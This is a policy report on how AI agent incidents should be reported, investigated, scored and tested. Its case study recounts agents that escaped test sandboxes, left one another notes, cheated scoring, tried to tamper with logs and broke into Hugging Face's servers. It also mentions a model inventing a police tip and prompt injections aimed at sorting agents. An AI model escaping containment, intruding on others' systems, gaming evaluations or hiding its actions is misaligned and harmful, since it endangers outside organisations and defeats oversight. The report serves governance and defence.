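Industry has drafted a reporting rule that would apply regardless of intent. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organizations that Nvidia helped form, proposed its Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4, 2026. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI智能体失控引担忧 英伟达等120家组织提议建立事故追踪机制* (2026), which relays an Axios report, members would have to disclose when an AI system enters or exploits another organization's systems without authorization, leaks confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report some near misses.

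Under the draft, an incident must still be reported if the agent believed its surroundings were simulated, though that belief may help explain the event. The issue had come up days earlier, when Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had attacked outside targets during tests that a configuration error had left connected to the internet.

The main regimes compare as follows:

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
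|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Fines under national law | Takes effect in practice with the high-risk duties, in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk, including a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | None in the code; under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | In use by companies that signed it |
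| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | An office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | In force from January 1, 2027 |
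| SAFE draft | Unauthorized access, leaks, continued probing and some near misses | SAFE, in confidence | 4 working days; public facts within 30 days where appropriate; progress on fixes within 90 | None | Draft |

Illinois's SB 315 has the same start date and fines as New York's law. Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois all define a critical safety incident identically. An event that California's law doesn't cover would therefore not be covered by the other two, however short their deadlines are.

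The starting point of each deadline also matters. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which is later than when it discovers something odd. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident occurred, and the deadline in the EU's code starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A company that investigates slowly can therefore report late without missing any deadline. A better rule would start the count when the company has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

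The party responsible for reporting also varies by jurisdiction. In the EU, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must first tell the provider, and the provider makes the main report. California's law puts the duty on developers of frontier models, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report. The state's emergency office, Cal OES, also takes reports from the public through the portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional.

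Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every developer of a model with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay," and the EU's voluntary code sets deadlines in days for doing so. The European Commission could not fine developers for breaching the Act's requirement until August 2, 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

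### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It ran the tests in sandboxes, isolated environments that were meant to have no internet access, and switched off the filters that block hacking in its commercial products. The agents could reach an internal server that supplied software packages, and this server became their way out. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first signs came two months earlier, during ordinary training:

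1. On May 8, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Within days, other agents were leaving one another notes on the server.
2. By May 26, agents had reached the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the notes, as well as some of the forbidden internet access.
3. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents in a hacking test. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it.
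4. On July 5, after the server had failed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, blocked the routes it had found and resumed the hacking tests on July 7.
5. On July 8, agents found a new way out. Over the next five days they collected login credentials that people had left exposed online, used them together with software flaws to enter Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.
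6. On July 16, Hugging Face announced the intrusion, which it had detected and stopped itself. It knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose.
7. On July 19, OpenAI received another alert about its own systems. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, compared notes with Hugging Face and concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

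The last step depended on luck as well as skill. In its investigation, Hugging Face also found OpenAI's server name and an account that the agents had used. Without those traces, and with no agent identifiers, Hugging Face might have taken much longer to learn who had attacked it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the unsanctioned message board between July 7 and 13. Within four hours they had found a universal way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and tried to tamper with logs. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 of them joined the attack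 on Hugging Face.

These figures come from outsiders with access to OpenAI's records, so they are better evidence than a company's own summary. But OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from June 26 to July 13, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. The account of what OpenAI's staff noticed in May therefore comes only from OpenAI, although the company had little reason to invent missed warnings.

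### Running the case through every regime

Suppose that all the regimes had been in force, that OpenAI belonged to the voluntary ones, and that each deadline started on July 20, when OpenAI made the connection:

| Regime | Does the break-in count? | Who reports to whom | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Probably not, because a hacking test is not a high-risk system on the EU market | Nobody | None |
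| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | OpenAI to the EU AI Office | July 25 |
| California's SB 53 | No, according to the state | OpenAI to the Office of Emergency Services, if it counted | None on the state's reading |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition as California's | OpenAI to the financial regulator's office, if it counted | None on California's reading |
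| Illinois's SB 315 | Same definition again | OpenAI to the state, if it counted | None on California's reading |
| SAFE draft | Yes, as unauthorized access to another organization's systems | OpenAI to Hugging Face as soon as possible, and to SAFE | July 24 |

Whether OpenAI had to report the incident under the EU's code depends on which model did what. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and the AI Act exempts models that a company uses only for research before putting them on the market. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also ran code on a Hugging Face server. If the prototype had acted alone, OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report anything to the AI Office.

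In California the argument is about deception, and the law excludes only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behavior itself. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But Arnold and Llerena note that this evaluation was designed to measure hacking on a specific task, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. They think the hardest condition to meet is a materially higher catastrophic risk, because nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited.

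They also wrote, in July, that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. On August 10 a deputy director of California's emergency office told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold." METR's finding that agents had tried to tamper with logs came out later that month. It strengthens the evidence of deception, though perhaps not enough for the hack to meet the threshold. These events illustrate Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law, that a company must already know the facts a report is supposed to reveal.

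If California had decided the other way, OpenAI's report would have been due there by August 4. In New York it would have been due by July 23.

The break-in clearly counts as an incident under the OECD's definition and as a control incident under the federal guide. Some of the earlier events, such as the forbidden internet access in May, also count as control incidents, at least under the federal guide. The failed attempt on May 8 was a near miss.

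OpenAI disclosed more than California required. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones or when. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to add that the models had used accounts on four other services during the incident and that it was notifying the services' owners. The technical report followed in August. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its safeguards in November, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

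A company that discloses incidents voluntarily can choose what to leave out, and it may attract more criticism than a rival that discloses nothing. Mission Local describes a Reuters report that tied OpenAI to another break-in, in which agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed it, and California's law did not cover it.

### Too few reports or too many

The events of May and June allow a rough comparison between lowering the reporting threshold and shortening the deadline. OpenAI's staff saw forbidden internet access around May 26. If the law had required a report of any control incident within California's 15-day limit, the report would have been due by about June 10, a month before agents entered Hugging Face. If the law had instead required a report within 24 hours, but only after harm to an outsider, OpenAI would have had to report on July 21, the same day it told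 the public.

An early notice would have helped only if the people who saw the warning had recognized it, and if the recipient had understood the notice and acted on it. OpenAI says that even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' messages. Still, the prototype behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the message board and the internet access existed, so a serious inquiry in June would at least have covered the relevant training period.

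Some security specialists consider near misses the most useful incidents to report. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, quoted in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), argues that nobody publishes anything about an agent that probes a boundary and fails, although other organizations running similar systems need to know. Unlike an ordinary software flaw, a tendency to probe boundaries may have no patch or identification number, so other organizations may learn of it only through reports.

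But a low threshold could produce more reports than the recipient can read. If each of the 35 million weekly users of OpenAI's agents set one task a week, and one task in 10,000 broke a limit, OpenAI alone would send 3,500 reports a week. An office with ten analysts, each reading four reports a day, could handle 200 a week. At one task in a million, OpenAI would send 35 a week, which the same office could easily handle. Nobody knows the true rate, so legislators can't calculate the right threshold in advance.

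Overreporting has been a problem under data protection law. After the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the UK's data protection regulator received about 500 calls a week on its breach line. After talking to its staff, roughly a third of the callers decided that their breach did not need to be reported. Companies were anxious about large fines and a 72-hour deadline, so they called to be safe.

Rules for counting incidents can reduce the number of reports with few drawbacks. The 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board were part of one connected event, and an official would have learned less from 1,200 separate reports than from one good one. The OECD's phrase "series of events" allows them to be treated as a single incident. If an update makes thousands of invoice agents send duplicate reminders, the deployers could tell the developer, who would file one report for all of them.

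Proposals made since the break-in show how easily drafters can fit a new definition to the last incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked California in August to extend its law to models in training and testing. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and the word "could" leaves room for near misses. It would not cover agents that took over OpenAI's own server, or an agent that deleted a customer's records without revealing them to anyone.

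*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes AI executive Darren Kimura, who warns that such monitoring would be expensive for smaller developers if it were eventually extended to them. His objection applies more to monitoring than to reporting, since it costs a company little to describe an event it has already noticed.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, would not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, even though the two members of Congress who introduced it two days after OpenAI's disclosure cited the break-in as a reason for it. The bill covers attempts to sabotage a shutdown order, models that hide their actions from monitoring, and large numbers of deaths or heavy damage. But it requires reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing," according to *OpenAI Models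 Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Developers should not have to report every bad behavior they deliberately provoke in a laboratory, but the exemption should end when an agent gets out of the test environment.

### A quick notice, then a full report

Much of the conflict disappears if the law requires little at first. Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice while the company is still containing the incident, followed by a thorough report once the incident is contained or when officials ask for one. They would require the short notice for a wide range of events and the more burdensome disclosures only for today's narrow categories. METR has suggested a similar approach inside companies, which would log every incident systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause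 investigations*.

Cybersecurity law already uses staged reporting. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, which covers essential services such as energy and hospitals, an organization sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that. Under the EU's code for AI models, a company follows its first report with updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

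A two-level rule for agents could look like this:

| Event | Quick notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| An agent causes serious harm, or enters another organization's systems without permission | Within 72 hours of suspecting it | Within 30 days |
| An agent breaks a significant limit but affects nobody outside the company | Within 72 hours of suspecting it | Only if the recipient asks |
| Near miss | None; the company includes it in a quarterly summary | Only if the recipient asks |

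The notice would need little more than the date, the agent involved, a sentence on what happened, and whether the incident is still going on. It would not have to include the cause or whether the agent deceived anyone. Where people are in immediate danger, California's 24-hour limit makes more sense than a 72-hour one.

Under this rule, OpenAI would have sent a notice about the forbidden internet access by about May 29 and another about the captured server by July 8. An official who read both could have asked for a full report before the hacking tests continued, but would have had little time, since agents entered Hugging Face on July 11, three days after the second deadline. The full report on the break-in would have been due by August 19.

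The rule would require little of the wholesaler. If its database agent deleted a month of orders, the wholesaler would send one notice through the agent's developer and a report within 30 days. A blocked attempt would only be added to a quarterly count. A misworded reminder that the clerk caught would be too minor to count.

Companies could still report a serious event as minor, and would have an incentive to, because a minor event needs a full report only if the recipient asks for one. The recipient therefore needs the power to require full reports and enough staff to read the notices. Requesting the logs for a few randomly chosen events reported as minor would make misreporting riskier.

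Early notices will also contain mistakes. In the first week after OpenAI's disclosure, Bloomberg counted three models in the attack, while OpenAI's later report names two. OpenAI first described a "pre-release model," then explained a week later that it had never planned to release the model. California's law lets a developer amend its report when it learns more. A two-level rule needs the same provision, because a company that expects punishment for an honest error on the third day will delay its notice until its lawyers are certain.

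## Investigating incidents and sharing the lessons

Officials can learn from a quick notice that an agent went wrong, but seldom why. Suppose the wholesaler tells its database agent to delete duplicate orders, and the agent deletes every order from November. The wholesaler can write the notice in ten minutes. Finding the cause, warning other businesses that use the same agent and publishing useful lessons may take months, and the result depends heavily on what the wholesaler does in the first hour.

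### Preserving the evidence

In their guide, NIST, NSA and CISA make collecting, retaining and analyzing evidence the fifth of ten practices. For the wholesaler, the first steps would be:

1. Suspend the agent and its sub-agents without restarting them or clearing their memory.
2. Turn off the automatic deletion of logs.
3. Copy the logs, memory, instructions and permission settings to storage that the agent cannot change, and record a hash of each file.
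4. Ask the developer and the tool providers to keep their own records, and the exact versions that were running.
5. Note how far apart the clocks on the different computers are.

Investigators need to act quickly because planted text may be in an agent's context only briefly, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, and may be gone once the task ends. They also list inconsistent clocks as a technical problem. If a database's clock runs 40 seconds slow, a deletion may appear to come before the instruction that caused it.

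The wholesaler also needs its orders back, but it should restore the backup to a separate copy, because restoring it over the damaged database would destroy evidence. It should also keep the agent switched off until somebody has checked the repair, which is the guide's seventh practice. A day after OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, its agents found a new way out. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guide recommends involving senior executives in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks.

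### What an incident report should contain

Two groups of researchers have worked out what investigators of agent incidents need to know. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from possible causes and ask what information would test each one. Pustozerova and colleagues start from attacks and ask what would reveal them. Applied to the missing orders, their main fields look like this:

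| Information | What it might show here | Who stresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and the model's written reasoning | The agent took "duplicates" to mean orders already archived | Both |
| Tools available, and tools actually used | It could archive or delete, and chose to delete | Both |
| Autonomy by design and in effect | Deletions needed approval, but somebody had switched that off | Pustozerova and colleagues |
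| Memory reads and writes | A stored note wrongly said that November was archived | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Delegation, identities and trust boundaries | A sub-agent wrote the note, and nothing checked it | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Planned and actual set of agents, with their messages | A second sub-agent, absent from the design, took part | Pustozerova and colleagues |
| Definition of the task | Nobody had defined a duplicate | Ezell and colleagues |
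| Training data, feedback and learning methods | Training had rewarded finishing quickly | Ezell and colleagues |
| System prompt and surrounding software | The software cut off the end of an error message | Ezell and colleagues |

A report form should cover both lists, because the wholesaler can't know at first whether an attacker planted the false note or a sub-agent made a mistake. NIST may separate the two. According to NIST's *AI Incident Response*, slides from a workshop on May 14, 2026, the agency plans to start with one workstream on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. That division makes sense for research, but a company filling in a form would have to guess which kind of incident it had.

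The wholesaler also can't fill in every row. It knows the task and the approval settings, but only the developer knows how it trained the model. More than 400 people attended the May workshop, and NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the remaining work includes clarifying what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for, collecting evidence, sharing information and updating NIST's general guide to incident response. The workshop came two months before the Hugging Face break-in, so participants could not draw on the best-documented case.

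Reports should mostly use fixed categories, because these make reports easier to compare and less likely to reveal private details. Most countries have no standard categories for AI incidents (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*). Cybersecurity has several sets, and CISA recently expanded its incident form to include details from ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). But agents keep failing in new ways that existing categories don't cover, so report forms also need a confidential space for free text.

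### From the agent's path to a cause

Once investigators know what the agent did, they can look for causes at the three levels described by Ezell and colleagues: system factors, such as training and the surrounding software; contextual factors, such as the task, tools and information in a particular job; and cognitive errors, in which the agent fails to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The approach comes from aviation, where investigators trace a pilot's mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the airline's management.

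In the wholesaler's case, the cognitive error was treating unarchived orders as archived. The contextual factors were a false note and an unnecessary permission to delete. The system factor was software that cut off an error message about the archive failure. Each cause needs a different repair by a different party. The wholesaler can remove the permission today, but only the developer can fix the software for all its other customers.

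Investigators can test a suspected cause by running the agent again on a copy of the database. If it deletes the orders in 30 of 100 runs with the shortened error message and in none of 100 with the full one, the missing text almost certainly contributed. But even with the full message, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 percent, because a rate that low can produce no failures in 100 runs. If 1,000 businesses ran the same cleanup every week, as many as 30 a week could lose their orders. The wholesaler should therefore remove the permission even if the developer fixes the software.

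The causes of some incidents will stay uncertain. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and the company concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, might have combined to cause the problem. A model's written reasoning helps investigators, but it isn't always reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the cheating.

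### Who should investigate

After an incident, an AI agent's developer usually has the best evidence and the strongest reason to find somebody else at fault. Aviation deals with this conflict of interest through Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention, the treaty under which countries recognize each other's aircraft certificates. Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens leads the investigation, through an authority independent of the aviation regulator. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative with access to the evidence. The investigators' only purpose is to prevent accidents, and courts decide blame separately.

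Annex 13 also sets a timetable. Investigators send a preliminary report within 30 days and should publish a final one within 12 months if possible. They can recommend urgent changes at any point, and whoever receives a recommendation must respond within 90 days. Investigators often miss these deadlines. IATA, the airlines' association, found published reports for only 96 of 214 recent accidents.

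Much of this could be copied for agents. If the Portuguese wholesaler's agent damaged a Moroccan hospital's records, Morocco could lead the investigation, with representatives from Portugal and from the United States, where the developer is based. Morocco could also hand the work to another country, as Annex 13 allows. Evidence may be harder to get than after a plane crash, where the wreck is in the investigating country, because the evidence about an agent may be on servers in other countries. A treaty would have to require developers to hand over logs and give investigators access to the model. It would also need to make urgent recommendations routine, since a final report after 12 months might describe a model that its developer had already replaced.

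The United States has tried setting up an incident investigator for cybersecurity. The Belfer Center's *Learning from Cyber Incidents* describes a 2021 Harvard workshop on how to build one modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. The government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, and the board's 2024 report on stolen government email sharply criticized Microsoft. But the board could not compel anyone to give evidence, and several members worked for technology companies. In January 2025 the administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. An investigator for AI agents would need a law that empowers it to obtain evidence and makes it hard to close.

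For now, developers choose their own investigators, and OpenAI also decided which weeks METR and Redwood Research could examine. Critics quoted by Johnson object that the companies rely on a few small research groups, and ask why the companies don't use established incident-response firms. Those firms have more experience with intrusions but less with agents' reasoning, so the best team would probably include both kinds of investigator. Neither kind can be fully independent while the company under investigation sets the terms.

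### Warning people and sharing what they can use

Companies should send warnings without waiting for the investigation to finish. The wholesaler has to tell customers whose orders disappeared, and the developer has to tell other deployers to switch off the permission. NIST, NSA and CISA cover this in their last three practices: coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also recommend giving outsiders a way to report incidents to the company.

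Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair in one respect, because the guidance is not binding and gives the hospital no right to an answer. A binding rule could require the developer to tell a known victim, within the same 72 hours as the quick notice to officials, what its agent accessed, copied or changed.

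Other companies need technical details that might be dangerous to publish, such as the text of a prompt injection that still works. Cybersecurity has centers for sharing such details. American banks founded one in 1999, and most other essential industries now have their own. A member that suffers an attack sends in the details, analysts remove the member's name, and the center warns the other members. Color labels show who may see each warning: red for the people who receive it, amber for their organizations and sometimes clients, green for the wider community, and clear for everyone. A center for AI agents could send deployers the working attack under an amber label and publish only the type of attack and the remedy.

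NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes sharing information from reporting to an authority. Sharing is continuous and runs in every direction, while a report is a formal notification about one incident. A company may tell its peers more than it would tell a regulator. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Four AI Agent Incidents Inspire Action Plan to Prepare for Autonomous Attacks*, Hugging Face briefed 650 chief information security officers after the break-in, and the Cloud Security Alliance summarized their insights in a post-mortem. Hugging Face, the victim, did much of the sharing, perhaps because it had less to fear from a lawsuit than OpenAI did.

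A US law of 2015 protects companies from liability for sharing technical signs of an attack if they remove personal information first. Operators of essential services asked Congress in November to renew it for ten years, citing threats from AI (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Even with the law in place, the number of warning signs shared through the government's automated system fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. A center that collects incident reports on AI agents would be just as vulnerable to losing a contributor if most of its reports came from two or three developers.

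### Scoring severity

A sharing center or regulator also has to decide which reports to read first. NIST, NSA and CISA ask companies to score the severity of their own incidents, and they list shared severity scores as future work. They suggest scoring severity by what the agent did without instruction and how much it affected internal or external systems.

The nuclear industry's severity scale covers lost safeguards as well as actual harm, a feature worth copying for AI agents. Introduced in 1990, the scale runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Officials rate harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and the loss of safety layers, and the event receives the highest of the three ratings. An event that hurts nobody can therefore reach level 3 if almost no safeguards were left. On a similar scale for agents, a blocked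 deletion might rate 1. The forbidden internet access at OpenAI in May might rate 2 or 3, even though it had not yet harmed any outsider, because it removed the main barrier between the agents and everyone else's systems.

Early ratings of an accident's severity can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident at level 4, then raised it to 5, and then to 7 a month after the accident. Officials should mark severity scores for AI agent incidents as provisional and publish each change with the reason.

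### Whether legal protection brings in reports

People report more when a report can't be used to punish them, and the best evidence comes from aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration opened a reporting program the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 NASA, which can't suspend licenses, took over collecting the reports.

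NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. Experienced pilots and controllers read them and may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove the reporter's name and send back the part of the form it was on. They issue alerts about urgent hazards and put anonymous versions of the reports in a public database. Someone who reports a violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. The aviation regulator can still record the violation if it learns of it another way. The equivalent for AI agents would be a reporting body that has no power to issue fines but is funded by a regulator with that power.

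Until 2001, Denmark's air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year. A new law then protected controllers who reported within 72 hours from punishment and kept their names secret, except in cases such as accidents, sabotage and drunkenness. They filed more than 900 reports in the first year. The same law made it an offense not to report, so the increase can't be attributed to the protections alone.

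AI companies have no broad duty to disclose incidents and little protection if they do. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in voluntarily. On November 16, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The case concerns the safeguards, not the disclosure, and silence might not have helped, because Hugging Face had already found traces leading to OpenAI. But if another developer's agent entered a system without the owner noticing, the developer's lawyer could easily conclude that it was safer to keep quiet. The SAFE draft contains no safe harbor. A private alliance couldn't grant immunity from a state's lawsuit anyway, though its members could promise not to sue one another over what they report.

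The argument against protection is that it can shield negligence. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the break-in, and a court may have to decide whether the company should have acted on them. If filing a report within 72 hours gave the company immunity, no court would decide that question, and victims could lose their compensation. The comparison with aviation is also weaker than it looks, because Denmark protected individual air traffic controllers from losing their livelihoods, whereas an AI developer is a company that profits from taking the risk.

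A better rule would prevent a company's incident report from being used as evidence against it in court, but still let the company be sued over its conduct using logs and emails that existed anyway. The US law on reporting cyber incidents at essential services, passed in 2022, takes this approach. Under such a rule, California could still have sued OpenAI over its safeguards, using the company's own records and Hugging Face's evidence. The approach is untested, because the regulation that would make reporting compulsory was still waiting for White House review in November, according to Mascellino.

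Engineers who report their own honest mistakes deserve the broader, Danish kind of protection, since they are in much the same position as an air traffic controller. Even that protection has limits under EU aviation law, which withdraws it for deliberate misconduct and for serious disregard of an obvious risk.

### Why counts are not rates

If protecting people who report incidents works, the number of reports will rise, and the public may think agents are becoming more dangerous. In Danish aviation, reports increased about sixtyfold in a year without a comparable increase in danger.

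Public databases have a similar problem. Volunteers and editors at the nonprofit AI Incident Database mostly collect news stories, and the OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news reports. Both are useful for finding examples, but their totals depend on what journalists notice and choose to cover. A deleted database at a famous company may lead to fifty articles, and the wholesaler's to none. Ezell and colleagues add that voluntary databases usually lack the sensitive details, such as the agent's reasoning, that would show what caused an incident.

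Calculating an incident rate also requires data on how much people used the agents. The number of people using OpenAI's agents grew 3.5-fold between late July and the end of September. If reported incidents had doubled over those weeks, incidents per user would have fallen by 43 percent.

Incidents per user is still a crude measure, because one user may run a single task a month and another a thousand a day. Incidents per completed task would be better. Suppose agent A has 40 incidents in 200 million tasks, and agent B has 10 in 5 million. B's rate is ten times higher, at 2 per million tasks against 0.2. Even that comparison could mislead if B mostly administers databases and A mostly drafts email. Large developers should therefore report quarterly task totals, split by product version and permission tier.

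Regulators would also have to estimate how many incidents go unreported, which they could do by having auditors check a random sample of logs. If the auditors found 50 cases of agents breaking limits and companies had reported only ten of them, the true total would be about five times the reported total.

### Attacks on the reporting system

An attacker who knows the reporting rules can design an attack that leaves no trace in the fields an incident report must include. A hijacked agent might also behave differently while the company prepares the report. The tool providers' logs would expose some of this.

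Pustozerova and colleagues also describe less obvious attacks. Someone could attack a company just to force it to file a report, hoping the report will reveal trade secrets. An agent that helps write the report could hide confidential data in the text. The remedy is to keep detailed evidence at the company and put much less of it in the report.

Publishing only totals can still reveal which company had an incident. Suppose an authority publishes the number of incidents in a category only once it has at least ten reports. A competitor could file nine false reports and see whether the category appears. If it does, at least one other company must have had such an incident, and in a small industry it may be easy to guess which. The authority should therefore verify who is filing, exclude unconfirmed reports from published totals and add small random errors to the figures.

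Officials facing thousands of reports will probably use agents to sort them, which creates another security risk. A report about a prompt injection may well include the injection's text, and the sorting agent could follow it. The authority should give that agent no access to email or the internet and let it read only one report at a time. Even then, the agent might obey an instruction to mark a serious incident as minor, so a person should check a random sample of the reports it ranks lowest.

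## Testing an agent before it is certified

Incident reports describe failures that have already happened in real use. A tester can find failures earlier by giving the agent many tasks under controlled conditions and counting how often it fails. The count depends heavily on the design of the test. In 2026, two experienced testers got very different failure rates for the same models.

### What the test plan has to settle

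A test plan has to settle five things before the first run, because changing any of them can change the result. For the wholesaler's database agent, the plan might look like this:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Version | The model, its instructions, the surrounding software and the contents of its memory, each with a date and a hash |
| Permissions | Can read and change any order; needs approval to delete; no email or internet |
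| Environment | A copy of the database with invented customers, some duplicate orders and a few misleading notes |
| Number of runs | 3,000 |
| Failure | Any change that the instruction did not call for, and any attempt to get around a block, even an unsuccessful one |

A pass would apply only to this combination. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) likewise argues that approval should apply to a documented set of model, permitted actions and controls. The tester should also run the tasks without the developer's safety filters, to see what the model tends to do, and with them, to see what a customer would get.

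Failure is the hardest item in a test plan to define. Brinsa describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the police a tip about a sighting it had invented. A spam filter caught the tip. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. A tester working from these prohibitions could easily have recorded a pass, so the plan should count any uninstructed effect on an outsider as a failure and have a person judge doubtful cases.

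*Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research showing that minor details of a benchmark's design can make an agent's measured performance wrong by up to 100 percent in relative terms.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent fails with the same probability, p, on every run. The chance that it completes n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent and solve for p to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing all n runs without a failure.

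| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at 100,000 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 percent | 1,000 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 100 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01 percent | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, but the test gives no evidence of that. A developer who wants to claim a failure rate of at most one in a million needs about 3 million clean runs. If each run takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent could finish in three weeks, which is expensive but possible. If each run takes 20 hours, as some security exercises do, the same copies would need almost seven years.

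A single failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent, so the developer will be tempted to test again. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the developer could repeat the whole test 20 times and submit the best result, the chance of at least one test with no failures would be more than 60 percent. The tester should therefore register the test plan in advance and report every attempt.

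The formula also assumes that the runs are independent, which is seldom true of agents. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, an agent that handles a scenario well once will probably do so again. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 275 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to roughly 1.1 percent. Agents can also influence one another directly, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board before the Hugging Face break-in.

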